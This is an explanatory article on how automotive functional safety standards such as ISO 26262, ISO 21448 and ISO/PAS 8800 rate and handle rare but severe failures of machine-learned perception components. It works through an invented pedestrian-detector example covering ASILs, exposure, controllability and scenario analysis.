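# How functional safety standards treat rare catastrophic failures of machine-learned components in vehicles

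## What functional safety standards are and what a learned component changes

Functional safety is the part of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. In a road vehicle, these malfunctions include brakes that do not respond and an airbag that fires on a clear road. The main standard for cars is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011. Carmakers and their suppliers use it to work out which malfunctions could hurt somebody and how much care each one requires.

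ISO 26262 was written for ordinary software, which people write line by line. Newer vehicles also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. *Overview of Emerging Safety Standards* (Ramesh, 2024), a presentation from General Motors' research division, lists neural networks for perception and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for planning.

In an invented example, a car's neural network detects pedestrians in camera images and signals the automatic brakes. It detects 99,999 of every 100,000 pedestrians in the car's path. The one it misses is always an adult crouching in the road, perhaps to pick up dropped keys. The training images contained almost no crouching adults, and the network never detects one, even though the camera, chips and code all work as their designers intended.

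### Harm, risk and safety

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines the vocabulary of ISO 26262. Harm is physical injury or damage to a person's health, in this case the injury to the crouching adult if the car hits them. Severity is an estimate of how bad the harm would be. It is high here because a car that does not brake at 50 km/h can easily kill. Risk combines the severity of harm with its probability, so the rarity of crouching adults lowers the risk but not the severity.

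A hazard is a potential source of harm, which engineers describe as behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. The network's blind spot and a broken brake valve are two possible causes of that hazard. A hazardous event combines the hazard with a driving situation in which it can do harm, for example failing to brake for a pedestrian on a residential street at 50 km/h. The same failure at walking pace in a car park is a different hazardous event with lower severity. Engineers rate each hazardous event separately on a scale of Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) from A to D.

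Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is risk that society's moral standards make unacceptable in its context. A safe car may therefore still carry some risk, and somebody has to judge how much is tolerable. The detector's score of 99.999% does not determine how much that is. Suppose that 10,000 cars use the detector and each meets 20 pedestrians in its path every day. The detector would miss two of those 200,000 pedestrians a day, and the cars would not brake for those two people unless a driver stepped in.

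Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the standard defines a hazard more narrowly than the general definition does, because it covers only harm from "malfunctioning behaviour". It is at least doubtful that the detector has malfunctioned, since it does what its training made it do, even though that training was not good enough.

### Which document covers what

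The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first issued IEC 61508 in 1998 for electronic safety systems in any industry. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, and the current edition dates from 2018. According to *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a set of slides from the British vehicle-engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, the principles are well established after nearly two decades of work with the standard, although some companies still treat it as a list of boxes to tick. The scope statement in the draft of the next edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when they work as designed. A camera chip that fails while the car is moving therefore falls under ISO 26262.

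The crouching pedestrian example falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). This standard covers unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in a specification or limits of performance that can cause hazardous behaviour even though nothing has broken. The example may involve both, because the network performs badly on crouching adults and the specification may not mention that pedestrians crouch.

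ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the AI elements in a vehicle. (A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, needs less consensus than a full ISO standard and usually appears sooner.) It tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system, and it extends ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. It also covers AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, which applies only where safety depends on the system's awareness of its surroundings. An example is an engine controller that uses AI to tune its own performance.

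UL, an American safety-testing organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its central requirement is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer can choose the engineering methods but must make the argument complete enough for an assessor to challenge.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives general guidance on AI and functional safety for all industries. It remains current, but a technical specification with the same title is in preparation, and comments on the committee draft of the specification's third part (2026) closed in April 2026. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the design and testing of systems that do all the driving,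 with or without a human on call to take over. ISO marked it for revision in December 2025, seven months after publishing it.

A developer of the car in the example would need several of these standards. ISO 26262 would cover the brakes and the computer, ISO 21448 would cover whether the car detects people well enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the network and its training images. All of them are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

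### Random and systematic faults

Functional safety, as Ramesh summarises it, deals with random hardware failures and systematic faults. Random hardware failures come from wear or physical chance, such as a solder joint cracking or a stray particle flipping a bit in memory. Nobody can predict when one will occur in a particular car, but over many identical parts they settle to a steady rate. Engineers can add up the rates for the parts in a circuit and compare the total with a target.

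A systematic fault has a cause in the design or the manufacturing process, such as a wrong threshold in the braking code. It appears whenever its triggering conditions recur, in every car with that design, until somebody changes the design. Nobody can look up a failure rate for an unknown bug, so ISO 26262 relies on written requirements, reviews and tests to guard against systematic faults, and these grow stricter as the ASIL rises.

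The difference matters most when engineers add a backup. If two independent sensors each fail at random once in 10,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in 100 million. But two copies of a program with the same bug will fail together.

In this respect a learned component resembles faulty software. Every car in the fleet carries the same trained network, so if one car fails to detect a crouching adult in an image, every other car will fail on the same image, and a second copy of the network gives no protection. Engineers usually fix systematic faults by comparing the software with its specification and correcting whatever deviates, but a pedestrian detector has no complete specification. Developers also put the network on the road knowing that it will sometimes be wrong, because they have measured its error rate on a set of test images.

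Treating a neural network's error rate like a hardware failure rate is misleading, because the two depend on different things. A chip's failure rate depends mainly on the chip and on conditions such as heat and age, while a detector's error rate depends just as much on who is in the street. Suppose a detector misses only crouching adults. If the car moves from a district where they are one in 100,000 pedestrians to one where they are one in 1,000, the detector misses people a hundred times as often, although nothing in the car has changed. ISO/PAS 8800 accordingly has a third category, which ISO's description of its scope calls "output insufficiencies" of AI elements, alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors.

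### An early diagnosis and what followed

Salay and colleagues described most of this problem in 2017, when ISO 21448 was still in preparation. They reviewed the first edition of ISO 26262 and found five places where a learned component would need different treatment from ordinary software, all in the hazard analysis or the software development process.

The most fundamental difference is in the specification. ISO 26262 follows the V model, in which engineers refine requirements step by step into code, then test each level against its specification. With a learned component, a training set replaces part of that specification, and a training set is always incomplete. A developer can still require the component to "identify pedestrians", trace that requirement to a hazard, and specify what data to collect, but has no rule for deciding which images show a pedestrian. Drawing on earlier work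 by Spanfelner and others, Salay and colleagues suggested that no such rule may exist, because people themselves seem to learn categories like this one partly from examples. If so, learning may be the only way to build the function, and a standard that insisted on a complete specification would rule out both machine learning and the function itself.

They recommended relaxing the requirement for such functions and asking for partial specifications instead. For example, if the specification says a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, the system can discard anything taller. This removes false alarms but doesn't help when the network misses a real person, which is the more dangerous error in the example of the crouching adult. For high ASILs, they doubted that more or better training data could ever bring the error rate low enough, and they also wanted fault tolerance. This could be a second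 recogniser with a different model and different training data, so that disagreement between the two would reveal a possible miss.

The first edition of ISO 26262 lists 75 software techniques, 34 of which apply to individual software units. In their best-known result, Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of those 34 have no meaning for a learned component. One example is a ban on using one variable name for several purposes, since a neural network has no variable names. Other techniques carry over unchanged, including tests at the boundary values of the input and the deliberate injection of faults, which for a network can mean breaking links or altering weights. The 40% figure is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because it mostly reflects how closely the list follows languages such as C. They also note that other established styles of programming fit the list badly. They proposed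 stating the purpose of each technique, such as making the software easier for people to check, and leaving the means open.

Two of the other problem areas went beyond the standard's wording. A driver who trusts an assistance system too much may stop watching the road and gradually lose skill, which creates danger even when nothing malfunctions. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no stable internal parts for an assessor to examine, because retraining can rearrange its structure. Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging that design.

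Their argument about failure modes, the remaining area, is less convincing. They reasoned that faults in a learned component can only raise its error rate, and that most ordinary software also fails by giving a wrong output for some input, so the existing failure analysis should still apply. That is true of each individual error, but a single error rate for the whole component doesn't show where the errors fall. A detector that always misses crouching adults can have the same error rate as one that occasionally misses pedestrians of all kinds. They came close to this point when they warned that training data may under-represent the situations that matter most for safety, because those situations are often rare.

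Much of what they asked for is now in ISO/PAS 8800. It includes a causal model of how errors arise in AI systems, an annex on gaps in ISO 26262's coverage of machine learning, and another on identifying software units within a neural network. A long clause on data covers the requirements for a dataset, its verification and maintenance, and its safety analysis. A developer doing that analysis ought to notice that the images contain hardly any crouching adults. The document also provides a method for deriving AI safety requirements and provisions for retraining and re-approving a model after vehicles are on the road.

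ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards, so those standards still cover the inattentive driver. It also does not specify how good a learned component has to be. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low residual risk. Each project therefore needs its own assurance argument. A developer who follows the document should find the gap in the training images, but still has to argue that the remaining misses are rare enough.

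### Where standardisation stands

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 and is already working on its successor. On 16 March 2026, it abandoned a proposed second part in the same format, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026). ISO seems to be changing the format more than giving up the work, since on 3 March it had already received a proposal for an ISO 8800-2 that would be a full International Standard. On 7 October it registered two projects for full standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), for definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), for general requirements. The abandoned part was to concentrate on machine learning, whereas the new Part 2 is to hold requirements for any AI technology and leave particular methods, including machine learning, to later parts. Rules written specifically for learned components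 may therefore take longer to become a full standard.

The same ISO working group began two supporting projects in June 2026, one on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases (2026) and the other on *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). The older standards are also being revised, and a second edition of ISO 21448 became a working draft in July 2026. National standards bodies began a twelve-week vote on the draft of Part 8 of the third edition of ISO 26262 on 14 October 2026. HORIBA MIRA expected the finished edition in the last quarter of 2027, and UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) listed artificial intelligence among the topics it needs to cover.

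In September 2026 China announced a further project, led jointly by Chinese and American experts, with participants from Germany, France and Japan. China's standards administration had approved it, according to China Radio International's *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026). The announcement gave no ISO number, so it is unclear how the project relates to the two that ISO registered a month later. Its stated aim is to supply the numbers that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to each developer. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, cited a failure rate for automated driving of at most one incident per 10,000 hours, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

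For a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 300 hours a year, that limit would allow 300 incidents a year. Li did not specify how severe those incidents could be, so the limit alone isn't enough to judge the risk. Three hundred needless stops a year might be tolerable, but 300 failures to brake for a person would be very hard to defend.

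## How a severe but unlikely hazard is rated

Under ISO 26262, engineers work out how bad each failure could be before they decide how rare it has to be. They do this at the start of a project, in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), following the procedure in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018). They define the function and list the hazardous events it could cause. They then rate each event on three scales, look up its automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) in a table and write a safety goal to prevent the event.

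### From hazardous event to safety goal

Engineers list hazardous events by combining malfunctions with situations. An automatic emergency brake can fail to brake, brake too late or brake for no reason, and each of these can happen in town, on a motorway or in a car park. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, did this for a system that keeps a car in its lane. They were working for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. They built 48 situations from four variables: the car's speed, the type of road, whether the driver was manoeuvring and whether pedestrians were present. Another team might have chosen different variables. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) cites an earlier complaint that ISO 26262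 lacks specific guidelines for doing this step systematically.

Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light or moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries that the victim will probably survive) to S3 (fatal injuries or injuries where survival is uncertain). An annex to the standard links these classes to a medical scale that grades injuries from 0 to 6. An event is S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing a grade 5 or 6 injury, even if death is unlikely.

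Exposure measures how often a car is in the situation, from E0 (barely credible) to E4. E4 means more than 10% of operating time, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E2 means less than 1%. For brief situations, engineers count occurrences instead. An E4 situation then comes up on almost every drive, and an E1 situation less than once a year for most drivers. The VDA, the German carmakers' association, has used statistical data to compile a catalogue of typical situations and their exposure classes, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020).

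Controllability is the chance that the people involved, usually the driver but sometimes passengers or people nearby, can still avoid the harm. C0 events are controllable in general. An event is rated C1 if at least 99% of people could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer than 90% could.

An event with a zero on any scale gets no ASIL. For the others, engineers use a table, of which this is the part for S3:

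| Controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 | A | B | C | D |

QM, or quality management, means ordinary good engineering is enough. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) gives a shortcut for the table, which is to add the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. An event therefore reaches ASIL D only if it is in the worst class on all three scales. If its exposure falls by one class, roughly a factor of ten, its ASIL falls by one level.

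Every event with an ASIL needs a safety goal, such as "the car shall not fail to brake for a person in its path". If the same hazard appears in several situations, its goal takes the highest ASIL among them. Requirements derived from the goal inherit that ASIL, although engineers can split a requirement between two sufficiently independent parts at lower ASILs.

Reading the level off the table is mechanical, but choosing the ratings that go into it takes judgement. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about cars that apply drive force when they should not. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior colleague settled the rest. The reviewers had trained on the same definitions and were checking existing analyses, so teams starting from scratch would probably agree less often. Wu and colleagues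 also gave the cases to nine language models, including GPT-5.5. The models described the hazards plausibly but rated them badly, and a major cause was that they misjudged controllability. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for ASILs on a measure that gives each level equal weight.

### Three failures of an emergency brake

Take the car with the pedestrian detector, once with a driver at the wheel and once as a driverless vehicle. An engineering team might rate three of its hazardous events as follows:

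| Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | With a driver | Driverless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to brake for a pedestrian in town | S3 | E4 | C1, ASIL B | C3, ASIL D |
| Fails to brake for a person walking on a motorway | S3 | E1 | C3, ASIL A | C3, ASIL A |
| Brakes hard for no reason on a motorway | S3 | E4 | C3, ASIL D | C3, ASIL D |

In town, the driver is already watching the road and can brake without help, so the loss of the automatic brake is easy to control. A driverless car has nobody to take over, which raises the rating two levels, from B to D. A pedestrian hit on a motorway is at least as likely to die as one hit in town, but most drivers encounter a pedestrian there less than once a year. For the driverless car, this lower exposure alone reduces the rating from D to A.

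Needless braking gets ASIL D with or without a driver, because the person who has to react is in the car behind. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) also lists some kinds of unwanted braking among its examples of ASIL D. In a car with a driver, needless braking therefore gets a stricter rating than failing to brake for a pedestrian in town. This gives developers of driver assistance a reason to make the system less ready to brake, and tuning a detector to avoid false alarms usually makes it miss more people.

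Becker and colleagues found the same pattern in lane keeping. With an attentive driver, they rated steering too little ASIL B and steering too much ASIL D. When they assumed that the driver had stopped paying attention, the rating for steering too little rose to D as well. Several reports of drivers misusing such systems supported this assumption, and some studies suggested that a distracted driver needs around ten seconds to refocus on the road.

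### Rare situations and rare failures

The hazard to a person on the motorway gets a low rating because the situation is rare. A rare failure would not lower the rating in the same way, because none of the three scales (severity, exposure and controllability) includes the probability of the failure. ISO 26262 defines exposure as being in a situation that can be hazardous "if coincident with the failure mode under analysis", as quoted in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). (SOTIF is short for safety of the intended functionality, the subject of ISO 21448.) Engineers therefore assume that the brake has failed and estimate how often the car is in a situation where that would be hazardous.

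Even if a supplier can show that its brake valve sticks only once in 100 million hours, the driverless car's failure to brake for a pedestrian in town is still rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. Lowering the ASIL because the valve is reliable would be circular, since the lower rating would excuse the supplier from the work that makes the valve reliable. Engineers also rate the function without its internal safety mechanisms, as *Deriving a representative variant* explains. A second valve or a self-test can therefore help meet the safety goal, but it cannot lower the goal's ASIL.

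People do confuse the rarity of a driving situation with the rarity of a malfunction. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) complains that some events had reached ASIL C mostly because cars are so often on highways and city roads, even though the triggers of the malfunction are very infrequent. The complaint is partly fair, because a high-speed event in town deserves a lower exposure class if cars seldom travel fast there. But the rarity of the malfunction should not change the rating.

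### What an ASIL requires

Engineers account for the likelihood of failure later, through the requirements attached to each ASIL. *Risk Management Core* (2023) calls this an implicit assessment of risk because engineers classify each event without stating a probability of harm.

The requirements for random hardware failures include numerical limits. Schildbach gives these as 10 failures per billion hours (10⁻⁸ per hour) for ASIL D and 100 (10⁻⁷ per hour) for ASIL C and B. ASIL A has no such limit. According to In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, the standard requires systems at ASIL C and D to meet a target but only recommends one for ASIL B.

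Each limit covers all the random hardware failures that could violate a safety goal. If the computer accounts for 3 of the 10 failures per billion hours that ASIL D permits, that leaves 7 for the sensors, wiring and brake unit combined. A fleet of a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would have three such failures a year at the ASIL D limit and 30 at the ASIL C limit. Most would probably hurt nobody, because a failure causes harm only if the car is in a dangerous situation at the time. Schildbach still considers the limits too loose for the public to accept automated vehicles, but adds that systems developed under the standard perform far better than the limits require.

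ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for software at any ASIL. The principle, as Salay and Czarnecki (2018) summarise it in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, is that the remaining risk will be acceptable if developers work with enough rigour. They count 83 methods in the software part of the standard, from coding rules to types of test. Salay and colleagues point out that the only error-handling method highly recommended at ASIL C is graceful degradation, in which the system falls back to a reduced function. At ASIL D, the standard also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

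The one alternative to the prescribed methods is to show that a component is already proven in use. For ASIL D, Schildbach gives the permitted rate as one incident in a billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to accumulate that many hours. A developer who retrained a network during that time would have trouble arguing that the earlier hours still counted.

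A neural network is software, so no failure rate applies to it, but many of the methods ISO 26262 recommends for software do not work on it either. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many would remain usable, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods remain. If people cannot interpret how the component works, testing is almost unaffected, but only about a quarter of the verification methods remain. A pedestrian detector usually has both problems. Its developer can measure its error rate on test images, but the standard has no figure to compare it with.

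Applying the hardware limit to the detector would not solve this. The detector that misses one pedestrian in 100,000 misses two people a day across its fleet of 10,000 cars. If each car drives 300 hours a year, that is about one miss every 4,000 hours, or some 24,000 times the ASIL D limit for hardware. ISO 26262 does not settle whether a detector's misses can fairly be compared with hardware failures.

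Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that a learned component should have its own numerical target. Their reason is that systematic faults add to the overall failure rate of a safety function, although current targets address only random ones. A learned component probably still contains systematic faults when it goes on the road, and developers have good techniques for estimating how often they will cause failures. In the paper's simplified example, a network that recognises stop signs is allowed to miss at most two in 1,000 without giving a warning, and other parts of the vehicle can reduce the danger further. To derive a real figure, a developer needs a target for the whole safety function that includes systematic faults, and Kläs and colleagues assume that such a target exists.

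### When nobody is driving

Controllability depends on someone being able to react. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to rate it for highly automated vehicles, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals, so they used C3 throughout. Schildbach expects a C3 rating for automated vehicles in general, since the person inside may be blind or may never have learned to drive.

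C3 is the cautious choice, but if every event gets it, the scale no longer distinguishes events. In the lane-keeping study, all five hazards reached ASIL D once the analysts stopped counting on an attentive driver, so they could not use the ratings to decide which hazard needed the most work.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose two measures to fill the gap. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a backup that can bring it to a safe state in time. Predictability is how well people outside the vehicle can anticipate what it will do before they have to commit to a response. They grade transferability from T0, for a seamless switch to a fully redundant backup, to T3, for no workable backup. The grade depends on a cautious statistical estimate of how often the handover succeeds for a stated type of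 fault and stated driving conditions. A design that relies on pulling onto the hard shoulder would get less credit on roads where the shoulder is blocked.

Counting a backup toward controllability would give engineers something to measure again, but they could end up counting the backup twice. They are supposed to rate a function without its internal safety mechanisms. If the backup is part of the driving system and moves an event from C3 to C1, the ASIL drops from D to B, and the backup itself might then have to meet only ASIL B. The case for counting the backup is stronger when it is a separate system. Becker and colleagues note that an unintended swerve may get a lower ASIL as a brake fault than as a steering fault, because with a brake fault the driver can still steer. Shinde and colleagues describe their measures as supplementary, but they also want to treat transferability as part of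 controllability in the ASIL assessment, so the backup could still be counted twice.

### A fatal hazard at ASIL A

In a car that also drives in town, the low rating for failing to brake for a pedestrian on the motorway makes little difference. The higher town rating sets the ASIL of the shared safety goal, which also applies on the motorway. But a driverless truck that only uses motorways has no town rating. Its failure to brake for a pedestrian would be rated S3 for severity, E1 for exposure and C3 for controllability. The function that protects a stranded motorist would then get ASIL A, with no limit on its hardware failure rate.

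Koopman and Widen (2024) describe a real example of a severe but unlikely hazard in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. A robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the person and then pulled over, dragging them underneath. The company tried to portray this as an unforeseeable freak event. An analyst who had foreseen it could well have rated it S3, E1 and C3, which is only ASIL A.

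In a 2016 comparison of safety standards for NHTSA, researchers at the Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory, objected that low exposure and easy controllability can remove a deadly hazard from the safety process. Their example was a car that leaves a motorway on a tightly curved exit ramp with adaptive cruise control still on. The radar may not work properly on the curve, and the car may hit the one ahead. They rated this S3, but exit ramps are only E2 and the standard's examples put the loss of a driver-assistance function at C0 or C1, so the result is QM. The researchers saw no clear evidence for such a mild controllability rating, and they cited psychological research showing that people are bad at estimating the probability of rare events. They concluded that, without valid statistics, the most conservative approach is to rate by severity alone, as the aviation industry's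 software guidance, DO-178C, does.

A common reply is that this would make systems more expensive, although the Volpe researchers also report the counterargument that carmakers can spread the cost over large production runs. Becker and colleagues defend the scheme on principle. They write that a low ASIL means only that the situation is rarer or easier to control, not that the harm is less severe.

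For random failures, the arithmetic supports lower ratings for hazards that arise only in rare situations. Suppose a million trucks each encounter a person on the motorway once in ten years, for one minute. Together they spend about 1,700 hours a year in that situation. Suppose also that each truck's brake electronics fail once in a million hours, a hundred times the ASIL D limit, and that drivers or diagnostics catch each failure straight away. Across the fleet, a failure would then coincide with such an encounter about once in 600 years.

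An E1 rating justifies relaxing the requirements only if the failure is independent of the situation. Whether a solder joint cracks does not depend on whether someone is standing on the road. But a detector whose training images showed no people on motorways could fail at every one of the 100,000 encounters a year, because the rare situation itself causes the failure.

### Slicing situations until each looks rare

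Exposure ratings also depend on how finely the analyst divides up the situations. Suppose a driverless car spends 24% of its operating time among pedestrians in town. That exposure is rated E4, and a failure to brake is rated ASIL D. If the analyst splits this situation by five kinds of weather, three kinds of light and two kinds of road surface, there are 30 situations. If they are equally common, each takes up 0.8% of operating time, which is E2, and the ASIL falls to B, even though the car would hit just as many people as before. Taking the highest ASIL among the situations does not restore the D rating, because all 30 are now rated B.

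Splitting a hazard into slices can hide its total risk, and ISO 26262 does not explicitly require quantifying the net risk of the whole system. Koopman and Widen observe that, in practice, the industry analyses hazards one at a time and treats the vehicle as safe if none of them poses an unreasonable risk. UL 4600, by contrast, highly recommends adding up the risks.

ISO 26262 addresses this kind of slicing by requiring engineers to choose a level of detail that does not lower the ASIL inappropriately. A note in the standard warns that a very detailed list of situations can do so. Shared catalogues such as the VDA's also make it harder to invent categories that lower the rating. But the standard does not define "inappropriately", so a reviewer has to notice the problem and object.

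It is sensible to list a detail of the driving situation separately only if it changes what happens after the function fails. Ice on the road meets this test because it makes a crash harder to avoid. Even if the detector has trouble with dark coats, the colour of a pedestrian's coat does not need its own entry, because it does not affect the injury once the detector has missed the pedestrian.

A car that does not brake will injure people in its path whether they are standing or crouching. Under ISO 26262, the hazardous event is therefore failing to brake for a pedestrian in town, with an exposure rating of E4. Crouching explains why the network failed, so it counts as a cause and does not lower that rating. ISO 21448 is less clear about this. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation*, it takes the terms severity, exposure and controllability from ISO 26262, but one of its notes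 describes exposure as the probability of encountering triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off the hazardous behaviour. On that reading, crouching adults do count towards exposure, and the network's failure to handle them is treated as a rare situation rather than a failure in a common one.

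## Dangerous behaviour when nothing has broken

ISO 26262 assumes that a car is safe as long as it does what its designers intended. ISO 21448 covers cars that can be unsafe even when they work as intended. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which ISO (2022) defines as an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency.

An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. One of ISO's examples is a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either kind leads to hazardous behaviour only when something in the traffic scene, which ISO calls a triggering condition, activates it. For example, an emergency braking system may misclassify a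 road sign on a highway as a car and brake hard. The performance insufficiency is the classifier's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a car.

Correcting the specification may not fix the detector that misses crouching adults. Even if the developers add posture to the specification and collect the images it then requires, the retrained network might still recognise crouching adults poorly, and the performance insufficiency would remain.

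ISO accepts that one could call functional insufficiencies systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different measures.

The definitions are circular, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* shows in detail. A functional insufficiency is something that contributes to hazardous behaviour, but neither standard defines hazardous behaviour, and the diagrams in ISO 21448 explain it as the result of a functional insufficiency. The paper fixes this by defining hazards by harm alone, and hazardous behaviour as any behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

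### From a missed pedestrian to an injury

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h and an adult is crouching in its lane 40 metres ahead. The functional insufficiency is the network's inability to recognise crouching adults. The triggering condition is the crouching adult in the camera's view. The network classifies the road as empty, an error that ISO calls an output insufficiency. The planning software keeps the car at 50 km/h, and this failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour. Because a person is in the way, it is also a hazardous event. The car will hit the person unless they jump aside.

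The car's design determines whether the network's error leads to dangerous behaviour. If the car brakes whenever either the camera or the radar detects somebody, the network's weakness is dangerous only when the radar misses the person too. ISO calls the weakness a multiple-point functional insufficiency in this design, and a single-point one if the car relies on the camera alone.

Misuse can contribute to harm at two points in the chain of events. A driver who switches on a highway function in town may create the triggering condition for the network's error. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the car can no longer correct the error, though they did not cause it.

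How long the error lasts also matters. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that a detector can miss an obstacle in a single camera frame without danger, because the car can brake a little harder afterwards. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes firmly (at 8 m/s²) needs about 12 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 40 metres away, the car can travel another 28 metres, which takes about two seconds, before it must brake. At 30 camera frames a second, the detector can miss the obstacle in about 60 consecutive frames before a collision becomes unavoidable.

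A network that missed 1% of frames at random would almost never miss 60 in a row, but the network in the example misses every frame that shows a crouching adult. Both can have the same error rate per frame. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore propose that engineers specify the dangerous pattern of errors, such as the total time an obstacle goes undetected during an approach, and limit how often it may occur.

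Engineers also need to know how often adults crouch in the road. In ISO 21448's diagrams, occurrence is the frequency of a triggering condition, and exposure is the frequency of scenarios in which the hazardous behaviour could hurt somebody. The two frequencies are often related. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) write in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that engineers who use low exposure to argue for a low risk have to take that relation into account. People who crouch in a road have often fallen, dropped something or stopped to help somebody who is hurt. They are more likely than other pedestrians to be in a car's path, and slower to leave it. An engineer who multiplied the two frequencies as if they were independent would therefore underestimate the risk.

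### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. For the pedestrian detector, the four areas might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an adult walks across in daylight and the car brakes | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera, as the developers found in testing |
| Unknown | Area 4: somebody crosses on stilts, which nobody tested, and the car brakes | Area 3: an adult crouches in the road, which nobody tested, and the car does not brake |

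The aim is to shrink the two hazardous areas, which *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes as reducing the number of hazardous scenarios. However, Reichenbächer and colleagues note that an area's size represents how many scenarios it contains, not how much risk they carry. Fixing 50 scenarios that each occur once in a century would improve safety less than fixing a common one, such as low sun.

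Engineers first specify the function and its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is meant to work. They then identify the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and look for insufficiencies and their triggering conditions. If the risk is too high, they change the system. They might add a sensor, lower the maximum speed, hand control to the driver in some conditions or make misuse harder. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the results are bad at any stage, they change the design again. After release, they monitor the cars in traffic.

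Under ISO 21448, engineers must set an acceptance criterion and analyse the causes of any hazardous event whose severity and controllability are both above zero. They do not assign ASILs, and they do not consider exposure when deciding whether an event needs this analysis. The driverless motorway truck's failure to brake for a pedestrian, which is only ASIL A under ISO 26262, therefore gets a full analysis under ISO 21448.

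*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* calls this a step backwards from ASILs, since the standard gives no reason for dropping so much information. A bruise and a death both count as "above zero" at this stage. A controllability rating of zero means that people can control the event "in general", so the process could also drop an event that occasionally hurts somebody. The paper's criticism is fair for setting priorities, but the cruder test is safer for rare lethal hazards, because an analyst cannot use rarity to exclude them from analysis.

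### Testing what is known and exploring what is not

Once the developers know that the car fails to brake for crouching adults, they can put a crouching dummy on a test track, vary the distance, clothing and light, and count how often the car fails to brake. They also need to estimate how often the scenario occurs in traffic, because the remaining risk depends on both rates.

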